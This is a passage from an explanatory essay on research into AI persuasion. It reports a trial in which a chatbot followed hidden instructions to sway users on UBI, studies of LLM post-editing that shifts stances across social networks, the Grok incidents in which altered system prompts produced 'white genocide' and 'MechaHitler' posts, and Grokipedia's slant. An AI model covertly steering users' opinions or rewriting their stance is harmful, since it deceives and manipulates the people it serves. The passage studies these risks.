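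Every week, the researchers also asked participants one of the three questions about UBI. The differences between the hidden persuasion group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no upward trend, and any of them could be due to chance. This counts against a rapid build-up of persuasion, but it isn't a good test of a slow one. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, so during most of the weekly surveys, most of that group hadn't yet heard it mention UBI.

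### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot may have reached too few people, or its arguments may have been too weak to persuade those it did reach. Velez and colleagues provide evidence on both explanations.

The group had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of them. To create more openings, the researchers added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digest in the sixth week and suggested economic topics on their home pages a week later. By the end, 60% of the hidden persuasion group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Other political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer chances, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

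The figure of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to another, including people who never saw the chatbot's argument about UBI. Someone who spent the eight weeks asking only about football still counts. Excluding such people would bias the comparison, because people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and taxes differ from people who don't, and nobody can be sure which members of the other groups would have seen the argument.

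It is still possible to estimate the effect on those who did hear it. If the instruction did nothing to anyone else, the whole average effect must have come from them, so the researchers divided the average by the share of people reached:

effect on people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Without rounding, the result is 0.068 SD, with a plausible range from zero to 0.136. The calculation divides by 51% rather than 60% because some mentions of UBI didn't argue for the assigned side. Among people who took the final survey, the instruction raised the share who got at least one argument for that side by 51 percentage points. If the more neutral mentions also moved a few people, 0.068 is slightly too high.

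People who heard the argument moved by only about a fifth of the roughly 0.36 SD measured after the open conversation, so rare exposure can't be the whole explanation. Rare exposure roughly halved the effect, and weaker arguments, together with any fading before the survey, cut what remained to about a fifth.

The arguments were short. The sentences naming UBI typically totaled 54 words in a conversation with hidden persuasion and 212 in the open one. People who heard about UBI at all did so in three or four conversations on average, so over eight weeks they would have read roughly 200 words about it, scattered among replies on other subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that AI's advantage over human persuaders came from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, expert humans could match an AI limited to human speed and length. A chatbot that adds only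 two sentences in passing can't use that advantage.

Fading probably contributed too. The average effect was 0.099 SD among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week. Membership in these groups depended on what people talked about, and the researchers thought of the comparison only after seeing the results, but it fits an effect that is larger on the day and mostly gone soon afterwards.

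Velez and colleagues also tested whether more hidden arguments persuaded people more. They reran each person's earlier conversations through the chatbot with the instruction switched on, to predict how many chances to persuade them that person would give it. The third of people predicted to give the most chances later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

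This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the trial was too imprecise to distinguish an effect that grew in proportion to the number of persuasive conversations from one that didn't grow. Proportional growth would have added only about 0.014 SD to the effect for each standard deviation of predicted exposure. The trial's estimate was −0.003, with a plausible range from −0.045 to 0.038.

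The chatbot mentioned UBI to 65% of the people it was meant to persuade to support the policy and 56% of those it was meant to turn against it, although the two instructions were mirror images. Its arguments against UBI often began by conceding the benefits. The hidden effect was 0.057 SD among opponents of UBI and 0.022 SD among supporters, though the open conversation had moved supporters more. The difference between the hidden effects could be due to chance. If it is real, a chatbot's owner may find it easier to push users in one direction than the other with the same instruction.

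### When the subject was already on the table

An earlier test with the same participants had a much larger effect. In late July, during the familiarisation period, the researchers paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and to give the other half a balanced account.

The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.101 SD three weeks later and to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in the following weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance. The effect lasted longer than average on one belief, that scientists agree social media is harmful. People who had talked to the one-sided chatbot were less likely to believe this, and the difference was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks after the first survey.

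Velez and colleagues treat this as similar to open persuasion because people had been told what to discuss. But the chatbot's aim was hidden, just as it was with UBI. The difference was that the conversation was about the subject from the start, so the chatbot could argue at length without seeming to change the topic. The researchers hadn't registered this test in advance, and it concerned social media rather than UBI. Still, it suggests that hiding the aim doesn't by itself make persuasion weak. The participants were paid to take part, but they were otherwise in much the same position as someone who asks a chatbot whether her daughter should have a phone.

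### What users noticed

Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot throughout, people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were more likely to say that it seemed biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend (by 0.13 points) and to keep using it (by 0.14 points).

These shifts are small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (SD) each, and they barely reach statistical significance after adjusting for the number of questions. But each is more than three times as large as the shift in opinions about UBI. A company that tried this would probably annoy its users more than it persuaded them. People noticed far more in the open conversation, rating that chatbot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than other participants rated the one that talked about autumn.

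The hidden instruction didn't clearly change how much participants trusted the chatbot or how many messages they sent. But the researchers paid them for ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to continue even if they had grown tired of the chatbot, whereas an ordinary user could switch to a competitor. On the other hand, participants had read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert to it than ordinary users.

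The researchers also took 437 messages that the chatbot had answered with a hidden argument and generated new replies with an instruction to persuade openly. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the original higher in 67% of cases, and in 80% of those where the new reply mentioned UBI. If these predictions are right, a company that argued more forcefully would make its replies less appealing and its agenda more obvious.

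### Where the estimate may be too high or too low

Several features of the trial probably made the effect larger than the same instruction would have in ordinary use. Opinions on UBI are fairly easy to change, and the subject comes up more often than most political issues. The payments kept people talking, and the added news stories and suggestions steered some of them towards economics. Before the launch, the researchers had also tested both models in open conversations about UBI, where the models moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. They had refined the instruction on real conversations as well. An attempt to change minds about abortion or a well-known candidate would probably have a smaller effect.

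Other features of the trial may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The instruction was deliberately restrained and given only through the system prompt, whereas a company can also train a model to be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks and knew they were in a study. Many of them first heard about UBI in the last three weeks, so in practice the trial tested a period shorter than eight weeks.

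The trial also provides little evidence about several other kinds of slant. Nobody has run a similar trial of a chatbot that leans the same way on many topics. The chatbot here was one-sided about one policy in about one conversation in 30, while a general lean to the left or right could affect answers about crime, schools, history and taxes. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would have more chances to catch such a lean. They could catch one that a company switches on after release because the answers to the same questions would change, but the extra chances help less if the model has had the lean since release, because there are no earlier answers to compare.

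The trial's design excludes that kind of latent bias from its results. All three groups used the same two models, so any slant from training was present in every group and cancels out when the groups are compared. The same is true of bias in the sources that web search returned. If both models favoured UBI without any instruction, everyone in the trial would have been exposed to that slant, and the estimate would be the same.

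How much years of use would increase the effect depends on how quickly it fades. In the social media test, the effect shrank by very roughly 19% a week. At that rate, the effect of steady exposure would level off a little above 0.04 SD, and eight weeks would produce about four-fifths of that. With no fading, a year at the same pace would produce about 0.22 SD, as much as the opinionated writing assistant did in one sitting. The weekly surveys and the social media test both make the lower figure more likely, though it would be somewhat higher if the chatbot kept finding chances to persuade as often as it did in the last three weeks.

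The trial also doesn't show how hidden persuasion affects people who ask for facts about the subject. Its participants had asked about a budget or a job application, and could ignore the added remark about UBI. Someone who asks how a minimum wage affects employment needs the answer and may have no other view to compare it with. The experiments on summaries about raw milk and fluoride, in which everyone read about the subject, found effects several times larger than this trial did.

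The chatbot also never agreed with anyone who had a view on UBI. A company with a real agenda would push all its users the same way, including those who already agree with it. This design couldn't test whether a few sentences a month would make supporters firmer in their view or more likely to vote.

### Years of slanted television

Fox News provides evidence on the effect of a slant that covered many topics and lasted for years. When the channel started in October 1996, it had to persuade local cable companies one by one to carry it, and neighbouring towns often got it in different years for reasons unrelated to their politics. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used these differences in timing to compare 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had Fox News than in similar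 towns that didn't. The two groups had shown no such difference in trend before the channel existed.

That comes to about 200,000 votes nationwide, which DellaVigna and Kaplan think probably decided the very close 2000 election. Republicans also gained about 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox News had hardly covered, so the channel seems to have shifted people's general outlook and not just their opinion of George W. Bush. Part of the effect came from higher turnout, so some of the new Republican voters may have been conservatives who would otherwise have stayed home.

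The figure for a town is an average, like the one in the chatbot trial, and it includes many people who never watched Fox News. To estimate the effect on viewers, DellaVigna and Kaplan used the same kind of division. In one version of their analysis, having Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 points and the share of residents who watched it by about 12.7 points. Dividing the first number by the second, with a small correction for turnout, implies that Fox News convinced 3.4% of viewers who weren't already voting Republican.

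The estimate changes a lot with the definition of a viewer. If it includes everyone who recalled watching in the past week, estimates range from 3% to 8%. If it includes only people whose diaries showed at least half an hour of viewing, they range from 11% to 28%, because the same votes then have to come from fewer people. The effect on the vote is fairly well established, but it is much less clear whether it came from many people who barely watched or from a smaller number of regular viewers.

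The effect was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000, so viewers do not seem to have learned to discount the channel's open slant as they kept watching. Fox News may also have influenced which candidates a party chose. Li and Martin (2025) report in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* that exposure to the channel increased donations and primary votes for candidates of the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, before the 2010 elections. A survey of average opinion could easily miss an effect like this.

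Joshua Kalla, who later co-wrote the chatbot trial, and David Broockman tested what happens when Fox News viewers switch to CNN. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes how they recruited 763 people who watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week in prime time. They offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September 2020, two months before the presidential election. Those viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. When quizzed on the programmes, they got 12.4 of 15 questions right, according to *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Picot's interview with Broockman and Kalla.

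Three days after the payments stopped, the two groups differed on many of the subjects the channels had covered differently. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the people paid to watch CNN were 6 percentage points more likely to believe other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a survey feeling thermometer. They also became 0.20 SD more doubtful that Fox News would report it if Trump did something bad.

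Their politics changed much less. Picot reports no effect on how they voted, and according to Lempinen, their attitudes to policing, race and climate change stayed largely the same. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to what each channel left out. Fox News viewers had heard little about American infection rates, and they believed CNN's reports about them even though most disliked CNN. A chatbot that leaves out the same kind of fact whenever someone asks about a subject could have a similar effect without making an argument that the user might notice.

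Two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox News, and Lempinen reports that their opinions had almost completely reverted. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many of the effects seemed to have disappeared. The effects may have faded more because viewers were again getting the opposite slant from Fox News for many hours a week than because they forgot what they had seen. The two television studies are consistent if a slant holds people's opinions in place for as long as they keep receiving it, and a new source can shift those opinions only while people keep watching it.

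People in the CNN experiment watched about 23 hours of political television in four weeks, while the typical person reached by the hidden chatbot read about a minute's worth of text on UBI in eight weeks. This difference in exposure must explain part of the difference in results. An ordinary chatbot user is much closer to the people in the chatbot trial, since few conversations with chatbots are about politics or elections. A model that leaned the same way in every answer about work, health or history would expose people to its slant more continuously, as a news channel does, though most of them would have chosen it for something other than news.

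## AI that edits posts in a social network

Fox News and the hidden chatbot influenced their own viewers and users, but a tool that edits social media posts can also reach people who never use it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how LLMs change the opinions in posts, then used a mathematical model to work out how those changes could affect a whole network.

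### What the editing does to a post

The researchers asked nine LLMs to improve posts that people had written on Twitter (now X) and to draft new posts from one-sentence arguments. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. The requests were ordinary, such as "Make the following post more engaging", and the researchers used a system prompt to instruct every model to keep the user's voice and meaning.

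Five programs then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts people had labelled as for or against. Their combined score put about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. The bias is the edited version's score minus the original's, averaged over posts from both sides.

Gemma 3 12B, the Google model that the paper examines most closely, made Twitter posts more favourable to five of the six topics (abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump) and less favourable to atheism. The other models had broadly similar biases, though a few showed no clear bias on some topics.

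Sometimes an edit reversed a post's stance. The table shows how often this happened with Gemma and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only closed model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | Luna: against to for | Luna: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
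| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |

Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main estimates, since few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. Including the reversals didn't change the overall pattern.

A bias in favour of both Clinton and Trump is hard to explain as a simple lean to the left or right. It may have arisen partly because the models turned complaints into upbeat posts. One person asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3-32B rewrote this as a question about whether people were "ready to embrace the power of experience", which raised the score from 0.035 to 0.985.

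The scores are also an imperfect measure of opinion, because they reflect how confident the programs are about which side a post takes. A post from a Clinton supporter asking Clinton's campaign to stop emailing scored 0.72, and an edited version that was no more supportive in substance scored 0.98. Edits that only make posts clearer should push scores towards the extremes on both sides, so they wouldn't explain a consistent lean in one direction. But this effect makes the size of the bias uncertain, and ratings by human readers would be a better test.

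The researchers also measured the models' stated opinions by having them complete sentences such as "Regarding gun control, I believe that". The correlation between these opinions and the editing bias was only 0.41, so one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. On atheism, the models' stated opinions were positive, but their edits tended to shift posts in the opposite direction. An audit that only measures stated opinions could therefore miss bias in editing.

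Other studies disagree about whether AI help makes opinions look stronger or weaker. Röttger and colleagues found that it made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't clearly reduce the effect. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy LLM use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in the number of neutral essays. Participants chose how much to use the LLM, so some heavy users may have had no strong view to begin with.

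The same paper shows that an AI can change an argument even when asked to correct grammar. A student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku changed the reason to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready.

### How the model works

In one model of a social network, people post about one subject and read their friends' posts. In each round, a person's new opinion is a mix of her starting opinion and the average of the posts she has just read. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed this rule for updating opinions in 1990. Because people's starting opinions always keep some influence, they don't necessarily end up agreeing.

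Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI tool that edits each post before anyone else reads it. The tool moves the opinion in the post partway towards a neutral point, the one opinion it would leave unchanged. It works like an extra friend whom everyone listens to and who never changes their mind. The same equations can describe a tool that explains posts to readers, such as the Grok feature on X that the researchers also audit.

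In symbols, λ is the weight a person gives to her starting opinion, from 0 to 1. (Some texts use λ for the opposite, a person's openness to influence.) If a writer's opinion is *x* and the tool's neutral point is ν, the edited post expresses

f(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν.

The number *m* is the share of the writer's opinion that survives the edit, so a light edit has an *m* close to 1. A reader's next opinion is then

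λ × her starting opinion + (1 − λ) × the average of her friends' edited posts.

The one-off bias is how far a single edit moves the average post, before anyone has influenced anyone else. If the average starting opinion is *a*, the one-off bias is (1 − *m*)(ν − *a*). To find the long-run effect, suppose that the average opinion eventually settles at *s*. One more round must then leave it unchanged, so

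*s* = λ*a* + (1 − λ)[*ms* + (1 − *m*)ν].

Solving for *s* shows that the total shift, *s* − *a*, is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

This amplification factor is greater than 1 only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With light editing, this requires people to give slightly more weight to others' posts than to their own starting opinions. If they give less than that, the network weakens the bias.

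The formula also assumes that everyone uses the tool, has the same λ, and has the same total influence on others. The last assumption holds if friends influence each other equally, but not if a few celebrities have millions of followers.

### The same edit in different populations

Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, the tool's neutral point is 0.7 and *m* is 0.9. The average post is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, so the one-off bias is 0.02. The table shows how far the average opinion would move in three populations.

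| Weight on starting opinion (λ) | Amplification factor | Shift after 1 round | After 3 | After 5 | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The shift grows because people who read slightly more favourable posts then write slightly more favourable posts, which the tool also edits. It stops growing when the pull of people's starting opinions balances the influence of the edited posts.

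If starting opinions were as spread out as in the paper's simulations (an SD of about 0.27), the final shift would be about 0.2 SD in the first population and 0.05 SD in the last. The 0.2 SD shift is similar to the one the opinionated writing assistant caused in its users in 2023, but it would be the average across everyone in the network.

A large factor doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. If the tool edited heavily, with an *m* of 0.5, the factor in the first population would fall from 2.9 to 1.3, but the one-off bias would be 0.1 and the final shift 0.13.

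In this model, if the platform removed the tool, people's starting opinions would pull the average back to 0.5. In the first population, a fifth of the remaining shift would disappear each round. Real people might instead come to treat their new opinions as their own, and then some of the shift would remain.

### Simulations with real follower networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on part of Twitter's network, with 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They used curves fitted to Gemma's edits instead of a straight line. In the main simulations, a randomly chosen 60% of users had the tool edit every post and the rest never used it. Users gave their starting opinions a weight of about 0.3.

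On abortion, 40% of the simulated users started out in favour, and without AI the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. As more users had the tool, the average opinion became more favourable. Topics with a larger editing bias had a larger shift in opinion in the same direction. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

The researchers then varied how stubborn people were and how many started out in favour. The largest shift in average opinion was 8.9 times the one-off bias. Shifts were greatest when people were easily influenced, opinion was almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the smaller side.

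The 8.9 is the maximum across a range of settings, and settings that produce it may be rare. In the simple formula, the factor is below (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require people to give their starting opinions a weight of about a tenth or less. That limit doesn't strictly apply to the simulations, because the fitted curves can, where they are steep, amplify a bias more than a straight line does, but it still suggests that people would have to be very easily influenced.

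The follower links are also the only part of these networks that comes from real users. The researchers assigned starting opinions at random, although people often follow others who agree with them. A list of followers also doesn't show how much one user influences another.

### How many posts would go through the tool

The simulated users who adopt the tool use it for every post. LinkedIn's experience suggests that real users are less consistent. The company offered a tool that polished posts, but its chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, said in 2025 that it was "not as popular as I thought it would be", Entrepreneur reports. He thought people feared that a post that seemed AI-generated would hurt their reputations. LinkedIn removed the tool in July 2026 and introduced a proofreader that is supposed to preserve the writer's voice, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,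 2026).

People can still paste a draft into a chatbot. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in which Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated. The share varies by platform. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites estimates of about 38% for Medium and Quora and under 3% for Reddit.

According to the formula, if the tool edited a random 40% of posts in the first population above, the final shift would fall from 0.057 to about 0.028. If it edited 3%, the shift would be about 0.002.

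Political posts may be among the least affected. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts. The fifth of users who relied on AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who relied on it least. But the heaviest users posted more often, and the same author's posts got slightly more reactions and comments when they contained more AI writing. AI-edited posts could therefore make up a larger share of what people read than of what they write.

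### Whether readers discount edited posts

In the model, readers give a polished post as much weight as any other. Röttger and colleagues tested a similar assumption by showing readers political paragraphs without saying that AI had helped write some of them. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human-written ones. The difference was 2.87 points for the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed little. The model may therefore understate the influence of edited posts when readers don't suspect AI.

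Readers who suspect that AI edited a post may react differently. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged messages and their senders more harshly when they believed AI had helped. More than a million people have clicked LinkedIn's button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). But readers are generally poor at telling AI text from human text, so they probably discount the clumsiest posts and fail to notice many others.

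Editing can also change how a post sounds without changing which side it is on. Chen and Chen asked four models to polish messages while keeping their meaning. After Llama 3.1 8B polished them, a program that scores hostility kept only 42% of its accuracy at ranking the messages. People may notice hostility that the program misses, but if they don't, a reader who would have ignored an angry rant might take the polite version seriously. The social network model can't represent this effect because it reduces each post to a single number.

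### Influence that changes, and other sources

The weight people give to others' posts also stays fixed throughout the main simulations. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments support the Friedkin–Johnsen model for small and medium-sized groups. But a social media feed is much larger, and people can scroll past most of it.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in the UK gave their opinions on three subjects, including weight-loss drugs, before and after reading Reddit comments. The overall spread of opinions changed little. Participants often kept their original answer, though the answer options may have been too coarse to show small changes. If people ignore most posts and occasionally change their minds a lot, a slight change in wording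 may matter less than the model implies.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tried a version with two changes. People became less stubborn as their friends' posts moved further from their starting opinions, which made the shift towards the tool's bias smaller. They also used AI less as their own opinions became stronger, which made the shift larger. Both results are odd, and the paper doesn't explain either.

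The model also has only one AI tool. If half the users had a tool with a neutral point of 0.7 and the other half had one with 0.3, the tools' effects would cancel out in a population with an average of 0.5. The effects of current AI models probably wouldn't cancel out this neatly, because models from different companies tended to change posts in the same direction. This similarity may not last, and the table of reversed posts shows that Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna already differ on atheism.

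Family, news and events also influence people, and an AI editor doesn't change most of what people learn from these sources. The model could include these influences in the fixed opinion that keeps pulling a person back. A realistic λ would then be higher than one based on social media alone, and the amplification would be smaller.

### Why AI agents are poor stand-ins for people

Some researchers replace the equations with LLMs that play people discussing a subject. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran discussions among 50 Llama agents, up to ten of which always held the same extreme opinion. With ten such agents, the others' opinions moved 1.5 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.5 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

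On three of the four topics, the agents moved by 0.7 to 0.8 points even when none of them held a fixed extreme opinion, so this may not be the strong amplification it appears to be. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, found that most of the models they tested were influenced mainly by their own default opinion on the topic. The agents may mostly be returning to the model's default opinion.

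Comparisons with people suggest the same. When Pohl and colleagues had LLMs imitate each of their participants, the LLMs changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. In a comparison of 20 groups in *DEBATE* (2025), disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 points among people and 0.33 among AI agents.

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), an LLM instructed to be neutral drew a simulated group away from extreme views. This result is hard to interpret because LLMs also played the people in the simulation, and LLMs tend towards neutral answers anyway.

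### How to measure λ and *m*

A platform could estimate *m* and ν by comparing users' drafts with the versions they publish after using the tool. Suppose human readers score the opinions in both, and drafts that score 0.2 become posts that score 0.25 on average, while drafts that score 0.8 become posts that score 0.79. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.54, so *m* is 0.54 ÷ 0.6 = 0.9. The neutral point ν is then 0.7, the score that editing would leave unchanged. Using the published version matters because people can reject or correct an edit, although the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study changed the AI's text only 23% of the time.

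λ is harder to measure, because it requires following the same people over time. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes an experiment with part of the right design. People estimated the proportions of colours or the number of items in a picture, saw other people's answers and revised their own over three rounds. The researchers could then calculate how much of the gap each person closed.

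To measure how stubborn people are in their political opinions, an experiment would need to show them posts from one side repeatedly until their answers stopped changing. If it stopped after one round, people who change their minds slowly could look stubborn. Someone whose opinion starts at 0.4, who reads posts that average 0.8 and who settles at 0.56 has a stubbornness λ of (0.8 − 0.56) ÷ (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.6. The experiment would also have to measure people's use of other sources, because the influence of those sources could be mistaken for stubbornness.

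Even with good estimates of both numbers, the model would still need a direct test. Researchers could give an editing tool to some randomly chosen online communities and not to others, then track the opinions of members who never use it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment on a purpose-built discussion platform that recorded people's comments, reactions and use of AI. Researchers could add repeated opinion surveys to a platform like this and run it for months. If the non-users' opinions moved by more than the one-off bias in the posts they read, that would be the first direct evidence of amplification among people.

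## Grok and the normalisation of harmful views

In the network model, an AI tool's bias is fixed, but a company can change a real tool's bias by editing its system prompt. The best-known examples involve xAI's chatbot, Grok. It answers questions publicly on Elon Musk's social network, X, so a change to its instructions also affects people who only read its replies.

### The incidents of May and July 2025

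Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that one person had asked how many times the streaming service HBO had changed its name, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary. Users posted the replies, and the news channel CNBC got similar ones when it tested the chatbot. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours.

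xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts. It had also blamed an employee in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation.

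Grok's explanations were useless as evidence because they contradicted each other. It told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to a news report on SpaceDaily, but it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea.

In a worse incident on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some of them unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. After testing the instructions, xAI blamed three of them: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. The company said these had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already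 in a thread.

Another instruction may have contributed. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) explains that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the previous weekend so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI removed that line on the day of the posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The timing fits xAI's explanation better, because the published line had been there since the weekend, but both could have played a part. None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so their writers may not have expected the result.

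People noticed both incidents within hours because they were blatant. In May, a question about a baseball player's salary got an answer about genocide. That month's instruction might have lasted much longer if it had applied only to questions about South Africa. The hidden instruction in the eight-week chatbot trial was similarly limited to conversations that came close to its subject.

A few hours of offensive replies can't change opinions through slow repetition, though news coverage probably brought the replies to many more people. But the problem has come back. The OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) reports that X investigated Grok again in March 2026 because it had generated racist posts in response to users' prompts.

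### An encyclopedia by Grok

On 27 October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had attacked Wikipedia as propaganda and promised a more truthful alternative. Because he had made this promise publicly, researchers started comparing the two encyclopedias straight away.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) analysed almost all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles in its first week. A notice on 56% of them said that Grok had adapted the text from Wikipedia. Of the rest, 11.7% cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it.

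Such sources were a tiny share of the total, and Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources of all kinds as Wikipedia. Ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result to Wikipedia's blacklist, which is an odd standard for a rival that rejects Wikipedia's judgement. Triedman does part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is linked to Wikipedia, though the study was independent of it.

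Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four LLMs rate Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. The models judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's to be biased. Grokipedia's articles tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties and to be harder on those from socially liberal parties, whom Wikipedia's articles favoured. Even Grok rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, though by the smallest margin of the four models. The percentages themselves mean little because the models' standards for bias differed so much, with Claude rating 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%.

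The differences between Wikipedia and Grokipedia can be small. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law that restricted abortion. Wikipedia reports this neutrally, while Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a program that estimates how likely a sentence's author is to support conservatives and how likely the author is to support liberals. They measured an article's lean as the average difference between these two estimates. Grokipedia's article leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republican politicians and 53% of 590 Democrats.

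Koch and Posztos then compared these shifts with the voting records of 1,022 current and former members of Congress. A standard score places each member on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). On average, the difference between the two encyclopedias followed a straight line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

They conclude that Grokipedia makes liberals sound more liberal and conservatives more conservative, rather than favouring a party. However, the formula suggests that it also shifts articles to the right overall. An article about a conservative with a score of 0.5 would shift 0.18 to the right, but one about a liberal with a score of −0.5 would shift only 0.05 to the left. This could reflect a right-wing slant in Grokipedia, a correction of a left-wing slant in Wikipedia, or both.

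The program also can't distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who merely describes them. Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia gave special treatment to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. The extra shift for those 27 politicians was small enough to be due to chance.

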